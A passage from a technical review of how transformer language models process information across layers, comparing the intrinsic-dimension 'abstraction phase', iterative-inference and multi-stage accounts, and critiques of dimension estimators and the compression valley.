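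The other contrasts fit less well. In the second pair, the clause about the judges separates "bakers" from its verb, which makes the sentence harder for people to process. This harder sentence has a higher ID before the peak, but afterwards the difference disappears or, in four models, reverses. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the early gap reflects matching a verb to its distant subject. The reversal may come from measuring the last token, which is inside the extra clause in the simpler sentence but not in the more complex one. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

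In most cases, the ID of the sentences used to test ambiguity declined with depth instead of forming the usual hump. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to the mix of words at the end of these sentences, and the variety of final words can affect ID estimates. So different kinds of complexity raise the ID at different depths, and only nesting clearly does so around the peak, which means that a high ID alone is not a sign of abstract processing.

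### Peak or valley?

An earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), placed abstract information after the ID peak in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. ID peaked early in both kinds of model. In the protein models, it reached a maximum of 20 to 32, then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7. In the larger image models, it fell to a minimum of about 22 at a relative depth of 0.4, then rose again.

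Valeriani and colleagues looked for abstract information by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours shared its label. For proteins, the label was a family of distant relatives with similar structures but very different sequences. The share of neighbours from the same family grew during the dimension peak, reached about 80% on the plateau and fell to 40% in the last hidden layer. For images, the share with the same label was highest near the dimension minimum. They concluded that the model first expands the data into many dimensions and then compresses it into a meaningful form.

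They also ran a small test on language with Llama-2-70B. Neighbouring representations were most likely to come from sentences with the same sentiment, positive or negative, at the first minimum of the ID profile (relative depth 0.3). This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who locate the same kind of information at the peak.

Cheng and colleagues reply that the difference may come from the methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's state. An average includes the states of early tokens, which reflect almost none of the text. This could change both the intrinsic dimension and which information is easiest to find.

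Valeriani and colleagues tested the effect of averaging on an image classifier. Averaging over positions in the image lowered the ID, especially in the early layers, but the hump remained. If language models behave similarly, averaging would explain why the two groups got different heights, but not why one found the information in the peak and the other in the valley. However, every position in an image classifier can draw on its surroundings in all directions, so the test doesn't tell us much about mixing early and late tokens. Calculating both kinds of profile for the same language model and texts would test the effect of averaging directly.

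The other difference in method, which Cheng and colleagues also mention, seems more important. A trained probe can pick out one property and ignore the rest, while nearest neighbours depend on everything the state represents. Suppose a layer represents ten yes-or-no properties of a text equally strongly, including whether its sentiment is positive, and a text typically differs from its nearest neighbour in three of them. The two will then have the same sentiment about 70% of the time, even though a probe could detect sentiment perfectly. If later layers represent the other nine properties more weakly, nearly all neighbours will match in sentiment, and the ID will also fall.

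Both groups could therefore be right. A property could become readable during the peak, when the model represents many things at once, and dominate the distances between texts in the valley, when it represents fewer. This fits the data, since the probes of Cheng and colleagues still do well after the peak, and the share of matching neighbours in the protein models is already growing during it. Cheng and colleagues also count the start of the descent as part of the peak, which narrows the disagreement further.

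If this is correct, the peak marks where abstract representations form only in the sense that they first become available there. A layer in the valley might work better for tasks that depend on similar meanings being close together, such as searching a collection of documents.

### The missing causal evidence

Nearly all of this evidence shows that the dimension peak and signs of abstract representations appear at the same depth. The peak could help the model build abstract representations, or it could be a side effect of building them. Both could also result from something else, such as the last token gathering information from the rest of the text. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't settle this and call for experiments that remove layers or limit their dimension.

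Baroni and colleagues ran a version of the first experiment. They removed one layer at a time, as Lad and colleagues had done, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer usually changed the predictions for nested sentences more often than those for flat ones. In four of the six models, the number of unchanged predictions also dipped clearly when the missing layer came from the peak. In Qwen the dip came just after the peak, and in Gemma it came late in the peak and was stronger for the flat sentences. The second and third contrasts in the table showed no such dips.

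This is the closest thing to causal evidence so far, and it suggests that the peak layers of most of these models matter for nested sentences. But removing a layer removes everything it does, so the result can't show that the layer's high dimension matters. Baroni and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and say that explaining the mechanism is the most important next step.

A more specific experiment would leave the layers in place and reduce only the dimension of their states. For example, researchers could train a model with a penalty on high ID in the middle layers and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size. If the penalized model did about as well on nested sentences, the peak would probably be a side effect. If it did much worse on nested sentences but handled simple ones normally, that would be good reason to think the model needs the extra dimensions to represent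 structure.

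## The view that layers refine gradually, without fixed stages

The four-stage hypothesis and the abstraction phase both divide a model into regions that do different kinds of work. The older view of gradual refinement, known as iterative inference, holds instead that every layer nudges the model's current prediction towards a lower loss, which for a language model is its surprisal at the actual next token. In the sentence about the river bank, the probability of "neighbours" might rise from 1% at relative depth 0.25 to 5% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.75, without the model ever switching from understanding the text to predicting how it continues. On this view, predictions change smoothly across the layers, and researchers choose where to place any boundary between stages.

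Lad and colleagues contrast iterative inference with the "circuit" hypothesis, which holds that particular components have specialized functions. They cite self-repair, in which later layers make up for errors in earlier ones, as evidence of gradual refinement. Their evidence for specialization includes induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and promote whatever followed it. They propose a compromise that allows gradual refinement within a stage and a change of function between stages.

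### Origins in image networks

The idea of iterative inference comes from research on residual networks, the image classifiers that introduced the running sum transformers now use. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers or blocks of layers from trained classifiers. The accuracy of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no running sum, fell to chance whichever layer they removed. Deleting one of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer residual network barely affected its accuracy, unless the block was one of the few that shrink the image. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks, and was still around 20% after ten deletions.

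Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. They concluded that a residual network behaves like a large collection of shallower networks whose results add up.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, interpreted the same results differently. They proposed that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of some features and the following blocks improve it. They tested this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. In the first three groups, the estimates were right on average from the first block, and their errors varied less from block to block.

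Greff and colleagues' account still had stages, with boundaries where the network changes the dimensions of its states. Image networks do this at a few fixed points. A language model's hidden width is the same at every layer, so the account, taken literally, would treat the whole stack as one stage. Any stages within it would have to come from training rather than from the design.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, supplied the mathematics. If a layer adds a small vector F to a state h, the loss afterwards is approximately

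L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it favors additions that point at least slightly against the gradient. In four image networks, the average cosine similarity between addition and gradient was negative at every block, and more strongly so in the higher blocks.

In two of the four networks, the first block changed the state by up to twice the state's own length, and removing it ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that low blocks tend to learn new representations and higher ones refine them. So one of the founding papers of iterative inference already described a division of work by depth, though into only two parts.

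### Guesses that improve at every layer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, tested iterative inference in language models. Their lens inserts a trained correction before the final output matrix:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The researchers fit a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to the model's final predictions, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. With this correction, predictions tend to improve at each successive layer and converge smoothly on the output. A correction fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss.

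A smooth tuned-lens curve weakens one argument for a feature-engineering stage, that the model makes little progress towards a prediction in its early and middle layers. However, the curve is also consistent with a model that is still building features in those layers. The lens's correction is a learned map, so it can produce predictions that the model hasn't computed yet. If layer 8 represents "bank" as the side of a river, the lens can already favor "neighbours" over "investors", even if the model doesn't make that connection until layer 20.

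Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on information the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the states and measured how much the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (ρ = 0.89). This makes it unlikely that the lens relies on irrelevant patterns, but it doesn't show at which layer the model turns the information into a prediction.

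They also repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors of the same length would rarely reach 0.001. The layers therefore move the state downhill far more consistently than chance would.

At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could be building features, moving information or cancelling earlier additions. The approximation above also applies to any residual network with small additions, so one would expect a useful layer's addition to point slightly toward lower loss whatever else the layer does. The result confirms that layers reduce the loss step by step, but a model with four distinct stages could do the same.

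Some predictions become less accurate in the later layers. When Belrose and colleagues gave models a prompt containing examples with wrong answers, the tuned lens predictions from some intermediate layer were usually more accurate than those from the last one. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on one such task fell to chance by the final layer. The later layers may be lowering the loss, because in a text full of wrong answers the next answer is likely to be wrong too. But replacing a correct answer with a wrong one is hard to describe as refining a single guess.

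The depth at which a prediction settles also varies between examples. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Examples that take longer to learn tend to need more layers, which is some evidence against any account in which prediction always starts at the same depth.

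### What removing and reordering layers can show

Belrose and colleagues reported that deleting any single layer except the first from Pythia 6.9B barely raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the actual text). In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues made larger changes to Llama 2 models. They skipped several middle layers at once, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them in parallel and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually, but faster on mathematics and reasoning than on tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of a text.

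Despite this tolerance, the middle layers seem to make different contributions. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with copies of a single middle layer, the models did far worse than when they skipped the layers. If each layer applied the same general correction, copies should have worked reasonably well. The middle layers seem to share a common set of coordinates, which lets them process each other's output in an unusual order.

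Pruning studies remove layers for good, to make models cheaper to run. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut out consecutive layers and repaired some of the damage with a little extra training. Scores on question-answering tests held up until they had removed a large share of the layers, up to half in the most tolerant models. Men and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how much it turns the state:

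influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer

They then removed the layers with the lowest influence and could drop about a quarter of them while keeping most of the model's performance.

These experiments, like the single-layer deletions that led to the four-stage hypothesis, distinguish a few essential early layers from a tolerant middle and, in some models, a sensitive group at the end. They don't separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because both occur in the tolerant middle. Deletion measures how much the output depends on a layer, and a layer that adds a redundant feature could be just as dispensable as one that adds redundant support for the prediction "neighbours". The evidence for a boundary between those two stages therefore comes mainly from the logit lens and counts of prediction neurons, with some support from the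 two models in which moved MLPs change their behavior halfway through the network.

Tolerance is also not evidence for refinement in particular. The contrast with VGG suggests that the tolerance comes largely from the running sum, which every language model discussed here has.

More targeted interventions can reveal a change that deletion misses. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) made one token's state uninformative at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the answer changed. On arithmetic problems, every token mattered about equally until the middle layers, and erasing a token's state in the second half of the model had little effect. By that point, the model has apparently moved the information it needs out of the question's tokens. This evidence of a change at mid-depth doesn't depend on the logit lens, but it shows where the model finishes gathering information,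 which isn't necessarily where it starts predicting.

The same paper found that Llama did not use its later layers more for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required it to combine more facts. One might expect a model that refines its answer step by step to use more layers for harder problems. This finding and the tuned-lens result that harder examples settle in later layers can both be true, because the measurements differ. A small adjustment between close candidates can change the model's top answer in a late layer without the model using its later layers more.

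### Normalization and weak deep layers

Deep layers may be easy to remove because of how models normalize their states. Most current language models rescale a layer's input to a standard size but add the layer's output to the original, unscaled stream:

x′ = x + F(norm(x))

Under this design, called pre-layer normalization, the stream can keep growing while each layer receives an input of the same size. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. The stream has length 2 after 4 layers and length 8 after 64. Layer 5's addition is then half as long as the stream, and layer 65's is an eighth as long. Their influence scores under the formula of Men and colleagues would be 0.11 and 0.008, even though the two vectors are equally long.

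*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this is a general defect of the design. It shows that the variance of the stream can grow exponentially with depth, so deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged and learn little in training. The paper proposes dividing the normalized input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slows the growth. In its experiments, models trained this way performed better, and their deep layers contributed more.

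If this explanation is right, the small steps in deep layers are partly a side effect of how the models are normalized, and a different normalization could change what the layers do at each depth. The small steps are not proof that prediction naturally ends in a long phase of refinement. Belrose and colleagues designed their lens mainly for pre-normalized models, which they call more clearly iterative than the alternative, so their evidence comes from the design most likely to favor their view.

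The explanation also affects how to interpret the long MLP additions that Lad and colleagues found in the final layers. Even the longest addition in the model can be small compared with the residual stream it joins. The ratio of the two lengths, which Jastrzębski and colleagues reported for image networks, would be more informative than the addition's length alone.

### An earlier dispute over BERT

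Researchers had a similar argument about BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words by reading a sentence in both directions. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for a series of language tasks and estimated which layers held most of the information for each. The tasks appeared in the order older language software performed them. Parts of speech came first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

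Tasks can have different average layers without being processed in separate stages, though. Suppose a probe for grammar draws equally on layers 1 to 12 and a probe for meaning draws equally on layers 5 to 15. Their average layers are 6.5 and 10, but the two ranges share eight layers. Tenney and colleagues also found that BERT's early grammatical analysis of a sentence often changed once later layers had encoded more of the meaning, so individual sentences did not always follow the average order.

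Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined these probes and found the evidence for the pipeline inconclusive. Their own probe also accounted for token position, random seeds and the progress of the probe's training, and they found stronger regularities in these factors than in layer depth alone. They disputed that layer number is the best way to explain the linguistic structure in BERT's states, but not that the structure exists.

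The same criticism applies to the probe curves for the four stages, which average over many words and sentences. It applies less to the stage hypothesis as a whole, which also draws on interventions and on the weights of individual neurons. BERT also has a different task and attention that runs in both directions, so its layers may divide the work differently from those of a model that predicts the next token.

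### How many stages, and where?

Researchers have proposed different stages, although they should find roughly the same ones if stages are a property of the model. *ShishuLM* (2025) describes a three-part scheme by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and late layers refine the prediction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three other stages and a method that locates their boundaries automatically, so that engineers can retrain only the stage that limits performance.

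| Proposal | Parts | Boundaries (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | First unclear; then about 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mix, compress, refine | 0.2 and 0.85 |
| *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* | Conceptualization, reasoning (active, then idle), textualization | Located separately in each model |
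| Gupta and colleagues | Guess, refine | About 0.5 on multiple-choice questions |

The proposals agree that the last layers turn internal features into output, and two of them place a boundary at a relative depth between 0.85 and 0.9. They disagree about the middle layers. The four-stage scheme has a boundary at 0.5, which falls inside the "compress" stage of the mix–compress–refine scheme. This could mean that researchers are imposing stages on a gradual process, but the schemes also rely on different measurements, and a model can change how it uses attention at one depth and how it forms predictions at another.

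One of these measurements, the mixing score, is the entropy of a token's attention divided by its maximum possible value. It is 0 when the token attends to a single position and 1 when it attends equally to all available positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* notes that mixing often peaks in early layers but can also be high in the middle of Llama-style models, so a stage can be only loosely tied to a depth. The paper still reports that layer behavior changes sharply with depth, and that looped models often repeat the usual stages in each loop. This favors the view that the stages are real, because a model that only refined a guess would not need to repeat them.

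Lad and colleagues' main reply to the gradual view is that layers fall into blocks when compared by CKA. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, for example, layers within a block arrange texts similarly, and the similarity drops at the block's edge. If every layer made a small change of the same kind, we would expect similarity to fall steadily as layers get farther apart.

However, a few extreme coordinates can create such blocks. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by how their coordinates vary together across tokens. Two coordinates with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When they removed these two coordinates, the comparison showed smooth change with depth instead of blocks.

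Linear CKA is vulnerable to the same effect because it squares variances. Suppose two layers share one coordinate with a variance of 10,000, and each also has 1,000 coordinates with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to those in the other layer. The shared coordinate contributes 10⁸ to the score and the rest contribute 10³, so CKA is above 0.999 even though the layers share only one of their 1,001 coordinates. We don't know whether this explains the blocks that Lad and colleagues found, but recomputing CKA without the highest-variance coordinates would tell us. The effect may be weaker in their measurements because they used only the last token of each text, and some of the largest outliers occur at the start.

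They also concede that the boundaries are fuzzy and that tokens can take different paths. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to distinguish from gradual refinement, unless it comes with a test for how sharp a boundary has to be.

### Testing for a break between layers

A change-point test could help by checking whether a sequence of measurements fits a curve with a sudden break better than a smooth one, after allowing for the extra flexibility that a break provides. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses this kind of test on training steps rather than layers. It fits an S-shaped curve to probe accuracy across the layers of 12 models and records how steeply the curve rises. In Pythia 410M, the average steepness jumped from about 40 to 66 at training step 256.

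On a depth scale from 0 to 1, a curve with a steepness of 40 makes four-fifths of its rise within about a tenth of the layers. But the model's steepness was already between 40 and 55 at step 0, when its weights were random, and it stayed in that range. A steep fitted curve therefore isn't enough to show that a model has learned a boundary between stages.

*HalluSAE* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false statements by language models, comes closer to a test across layers. It identifies a transition zone from layer 23 to layer 35. When the researchers resampled their data, the zone started at layer 23.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They also report effect sizes between neighbouring phases, which they regard as strong evidence of qualitative shifts.

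Neither check rules out gradual change. With enough data, a smooth curve crosses a fixed threshold at nearly the same layer in every resample. Effect sizes can also be large without a break. If a quantity rises by exactly 1 at each of 40 layers, the averages of the first and second halves differ by 20, or about 3.4 standard deviations. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. Splitting the layers almost anywhere else would also produce a large effect, which could be mistaken for evidence of a boundary.

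Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, take the opposite approach and describe all the layers with one rule. For each document and layer, they calculate how far the document's average state lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. They also calculate the participation ratio of the token states. These two numbers place the document at a point x on a map, and the layers move it from point to point. If v is the size and direction of one layer's step, the next step is

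v′ = αv + F(x) + noise

The push F depends on the document's position on the map but not on the layer. For eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers, α was close to zero, so the next step did not depend on the previous one. The models' typical paths entered a small central region at a median relative depth of 0.11 and stayed there. For 156 networks with random weights, α was 0.29, and most paths drifted away from that region. The "phases" in the title are these two behaviors of trained and untrained networks, rather than stages from early to late layers.

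This picture resembles iterative inference, with a short early phase of rapid change followed by many small steps under the same rule. But Song and colleagues assumed that the rule is the same at every layer and did not test this against an alternative. Any differences between layers that this rule misses go into the noise term, which was typically about twice as large as the push in trained models and could easily include the effects of distinct stages. They also left out the embedding and the final layer, and two numbers per document may not capture a change from building features to predicting tokens. They could test for stages by letting F differ above and below some depth and checking whether this improves predictions for models not used in the fit.

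### Steady improvement through distinct steps

Steady improvement and distinct steps can occur together, although both sides tend to assume they can't. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) gives an example. It studies small transformers trained on text from an artificial grammar with a known number of levels, for which one can calculate the best possible prediction at each stage of analysis. The simplest prediction uses only neighbouring tokens, and later ones use more of the hidden structure.

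When the transformer had as many layers as the grammar had levels, a linear readout could recover the first prediction after layer 1, the second after layer 2, and so on. Each layer improved the guess, consistent with iterative inference, by completing a different step of the analysis. A curve of prediction quality alone would look like gradual refinement and would not show the separate steps.

Natural language has no fixed number of levels, and large models have far more layers than these small ones, so the steps may not line up with layers in the same way. Averaging over tokens can also hide sharp transitions, so a fair test would look for them in individual tokens and measure what kind of computation each layer does as well as how good its prediction is.

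## Whether the dimension peak belongs to the model or to the measurement

The case for an abstraction phase starts from a curve of estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) that rises, peaks and falls with depth. An estimate can change because the model's states change or because the estimator responds to something else, such as the mix of words in the dataset. There are three main reasons to doubt that the peak belongs to the model. The true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, according to a mathematical proof. The choice of final words can reverse the result of an ID comparison. And some researchers who measured the middle layers differently found a valley where Cheng and colleagues found a peak.

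### A proof that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's states, even roughly. They start from a strict definition. Draw a ball of radius r around a point x, and let P(r) be the probability that a random data point falls inside it. The pointwise dimension at x is

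d(x) = limit of log P(r) / log r, as r shrinks to 0

On a flat sheet, halving the radius of a ball around a point quarters the probability inside it, so the intrinsic dimension d is 2. TwoNN and GRIDE both estimate d.

A function is Lipschitz if, for some number L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Within a layer, matrix multiplication, the usual activation functions, normalization and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz when its inputs stay within a bounded region, but not when they can be arbitrarily large.

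A Lipschitz layer cannot raise the dimension. A layer with Lipschitz constant L sends every point within r of x to within Lr of x's image, so the ball of radius Lr around that image holds at least as much probability as the original ball. The factor L doesn't affect the limit, because log L is constant while the magnitude of log r grows without bound as r shrinks. Probability therefore can't fall off faster with shrinking radius after the layer than before it.

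The true profile can only be flat or falling, but nearly all published profiles rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the bias in the estimates isn't consistent from layer to layer, so the shape of the curve isn't meaningful either. They also checked whether pooling separate groups of data could cause the rise, but in the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimate rose even within single classes of images.

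For language models they prove the stronger result that, by the strict definition, the true ID is 0 at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so one could in principle list all texts of finite length, and with them all the states a model can produce. Any set of points that can be listed this way has a dimension of exactly 0.

### Dimension at a finite distance

The zero result is correct, but it suggests that the strict definition is unsuitable for text. A newspaper photograph is a finite set of ink dots, so its dimension is also 0 by this definition, even though locating a dot on the page takes two coordinates. A useful measure would instead count the directions in which points vary at the distances that separate neighbouring points.

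A layer can raise the dimension measured at a finite distance. Suppose 10,000 points lie on a strip 100 metres long and 1 millimetre wide. They are about a centimetre apart along the strip, which is ten times its width, so an estimator will find a dimension close to 1. If a layer stretches the strip to a width of 100 metres, the estimate will rise to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz, with L equal to 100,000, and the strip's strict dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch. The higher estimate still reflects a real change, because the strip's width hardly affected distances between neighbours before and now affects them as much as its length does. Ansuini and colleagues saw a similar effect when a network removed differences in brightness and the other differences between images began to show in the estimate.

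Cheng and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" (ID) in both senses. They define it as the number of features needed to describe the data locally with minimal loss, and note that in almost every real system it depends on the size of the neighbourhood. They also mention a stricter definition, the dimension of the region that the data come from. The proof rules out reading their curves in this stricter sense but doesn't affect the first definition.

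Schulte and Rügamer also tested the estimators on simulated data, with 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. TwoNN and a related estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically with the true dimension. An estimate on the order of ten is therefore weak evidence that the states have only about ten independent directions, even at a finite distance.

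### What makes the estimates rise

To find out what drives the curves, Schulte and Rügamer repeated the standard measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. If the k-th neighbour is at distance 10 and the 2k-th at 11, the large-k formula gives a dimension of about 7.3. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, it gives 14.2. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster than those to near ones, and the estimate fell.

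The distances grow closely in step with the length of the states, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this increase in length a likely cause. But length alone can't explain the peak, because doubling every vector would move the two neighbours to distances of 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged. The states must also spread into new directions, or spread more evenly over the ones they already use.

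They could rule out hidden width as an explanation for the peak because it is the same at every layer. They could also rule out the average cosine similarity between texts, which barely changes with depth, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, matched the ID curve most closely. It rose strongly in the early layers and fell later. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that ID curves reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

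This explanation weakens the case for an abstraction phase less than the proof seems to. If the states spread over the most directions in the middle layers, that is still a property of the model, and it is quite close to what Cheng and colleagues mean by a high-dimensional phase. It would mainly mean that PCA could detect the phase without using nearest neighbours. But the match between the two curves is only modest evidence that one quantity drives the other, because many things in a model rise and then fall with depth. Comparing the curves in untrained language models would be a better test. In image classifiers, Ansuini and colleagues found that training reshaped the ID profile but barely changed the PCA profile.

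### Nouns, prepositions and the final word

Osman and colleagues point to a problem with the data rather than the estimator. Two of them, Marco Baroni and Iuri Macocco, had also worked on the original study of the abstraction phase. The team took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a chosen word in the fourth sentence, and estimated the ID of the last-token states in Qwen3-8B.

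Texts that ended in nouns had a higher ID at nearly every layer than texts that ended in prepositions, but the noun texts ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition texts in about 43. When each set had 25 different final words, with 400 texts per word, the preposition texts had the higher ID, so the first result doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings.

The explanation is that states of the same word tend to cluster, even in different contexts. Suppose a dataset has N texts that end in n different words, with the same number of texts for each word:

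m = N/n

Each text then has m − 1 others that end in the same word. In the notation of Osman and colleagues, GRIDE compares neighbour k/2 with neighbour k. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can end in the same word as the text itself. Once k reaches m, the more distant neighbour has to end in a different word. This happens when

N/n = k, or n = N/k

The transition is complete when k/2 reaches m, because the nearer neighbour must then also end in a different word. With N = 10,000 and k = 64, the transition starts at 10,000/64, or about 156 different words, and ends at about 313. The table shows three of the datasets on either side of this range.

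| Different nouns | Texts per noun | Can the 32nd neighbour share the noun? | Can the 64th? | Smallest possible share of the 64 neighbours with another noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| 250 | 40 | Yes | No | 39% |
| 500 | 20 | No | No | 70% |

Before the transition, adding nouns lowers the estimate, probably because each noun then has fewer texts to show how its state varies with context. After the transition, when the estimate reflects differences between nouns, adding nouns raises it until nearly all neighbours already end in different words.

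With no adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the transition in all eight models tested, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When Osman and colleagues plotted ID against k/m, the curves for scales from 16 to 512 nearly coincided and rose as k/m passed 1. A different estimator gave the same transition points.

It also explains the reversal. The unmatched comparison used k = 128, with an average of about 230 texts per preposition but only about 4 per noun. The preposition estimate therefore mostly measured variation within a word, while the noun estimate measured differences between words. With 400 texts per word, both estimates measured variation within a word, and prepositions varied more.

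### Frequent words in ordinary text

The usual datasets don't control the final word. Cheng and colleagues cut their texts off after 20 words, regardless of what the last one was, so common words end many texts and most words end very few. Osman and colleagues did not analyze datasets of this kind, but their argument suggests what might happen.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts end in "the". Each has 499 others with the same final word, more than enough to fill a neighbourhood of 64. If a rarer word ends only three texts, each has just two others that share it. A single ID estimate would then combine variation among texts that share a common final word with differences between texts that end in different rare words.

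The size of the effect depends on how many texts end in common words. Suppose the neighbourhoods within these clusters have a dimension of 5 and all the others have a dimension of 20. If 5% of texts lie in such clusters, the overall TwoNN estimate is 17.4. If 40% do, because they end in common words or punctuation marks, the estimate is 9.1. If the middle layers then break up the clusters by separating texts according to context, the estimate could rise from 9.1 towards 20, even if the states of texts with rarer final words kept the same dimension throughout.

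The shuffled-text control partly answers this, because it shows that word frequencies alone can't produce the peak. But coherent text may break up the clusters while shuffled text leaves them intact. The peak would then still come from processing language, but it would partly reflect the clusters breaking up rather than any growth in the number of features the model represents.

Osman and colleagues answer the objection more directly. In one of their datasets all 10,000 texts end in the same noun, and in another every text ends in a different noun. The proportion of neighbours that share a final word is therefore fixed at 100% in the first dataset and zero in the second, so it can't change with depth. They report that the central peak is relatively stable across scales and datasets and appears on both sides of the transition. They also measured what proportion of a text's nearest neighbours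 ended in the same noun, when enough texts shared that noun to fill the neighbourhood. This proportion stayed close to 100% through the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, so the clusters were still largely intact there.

The clusters loosened in the later layers, and the share of same-word neighbours fell to between 20% and 40% by the final layer in the datasets with the most nouns. In datasets at the transition, the ID profile had a second, sharper peak in these layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact of the change in neighbours. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied also had a second peak near the output, and frequent final words may have helped to produce it. Measuring the share of same-word neighbours at each layer on the texts Cheng and colleagues used would show whether this is likely.

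### The compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that the middle layers of Pythia models have low dimension. They measured how evenly the squared lengths of all the token states in one text are spread over straight directions. They used the same entropy as in the effective rank but did not first subtract the average state.

In Pythia, this entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the output, a pattern known as the compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger models, up to one billion parameters. BERT, which processes text in both directions, kept a fairly high entropy throughout. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a valley, but four other kinds of image transformer did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence leads it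 to filter out unneeded detail in its middle layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found a similar early drop and later rise in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the entropy peaking around layers 27 and 28.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the valley to the first token, which in many models is a special marker placed at the start of every text. In the early layers, a few coordinates of this token's state vector become very large, and the vector's length grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In six models from five families, the entropy dropped at the layers where this happened. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in the entropy was −0.9.

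One very long vector is bound to lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The total squared length along that direction is M + αR. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the table of states, σ₁² is the greatest such total for any direction, so

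σ₁² ≥ M + αR

When M is much larger than R, almost all of the total squared length lies along one direction, regardless of the other tokens' states. For example, if a text has 100 tokens whose states all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If the first state grows to a length of 100, the largest share becomes 10,000/10,099, and the entropy drops to 0.14 bits. The effective number of directions falls from 100 to about 1.1, although 99 of the 100 states haven't changed.

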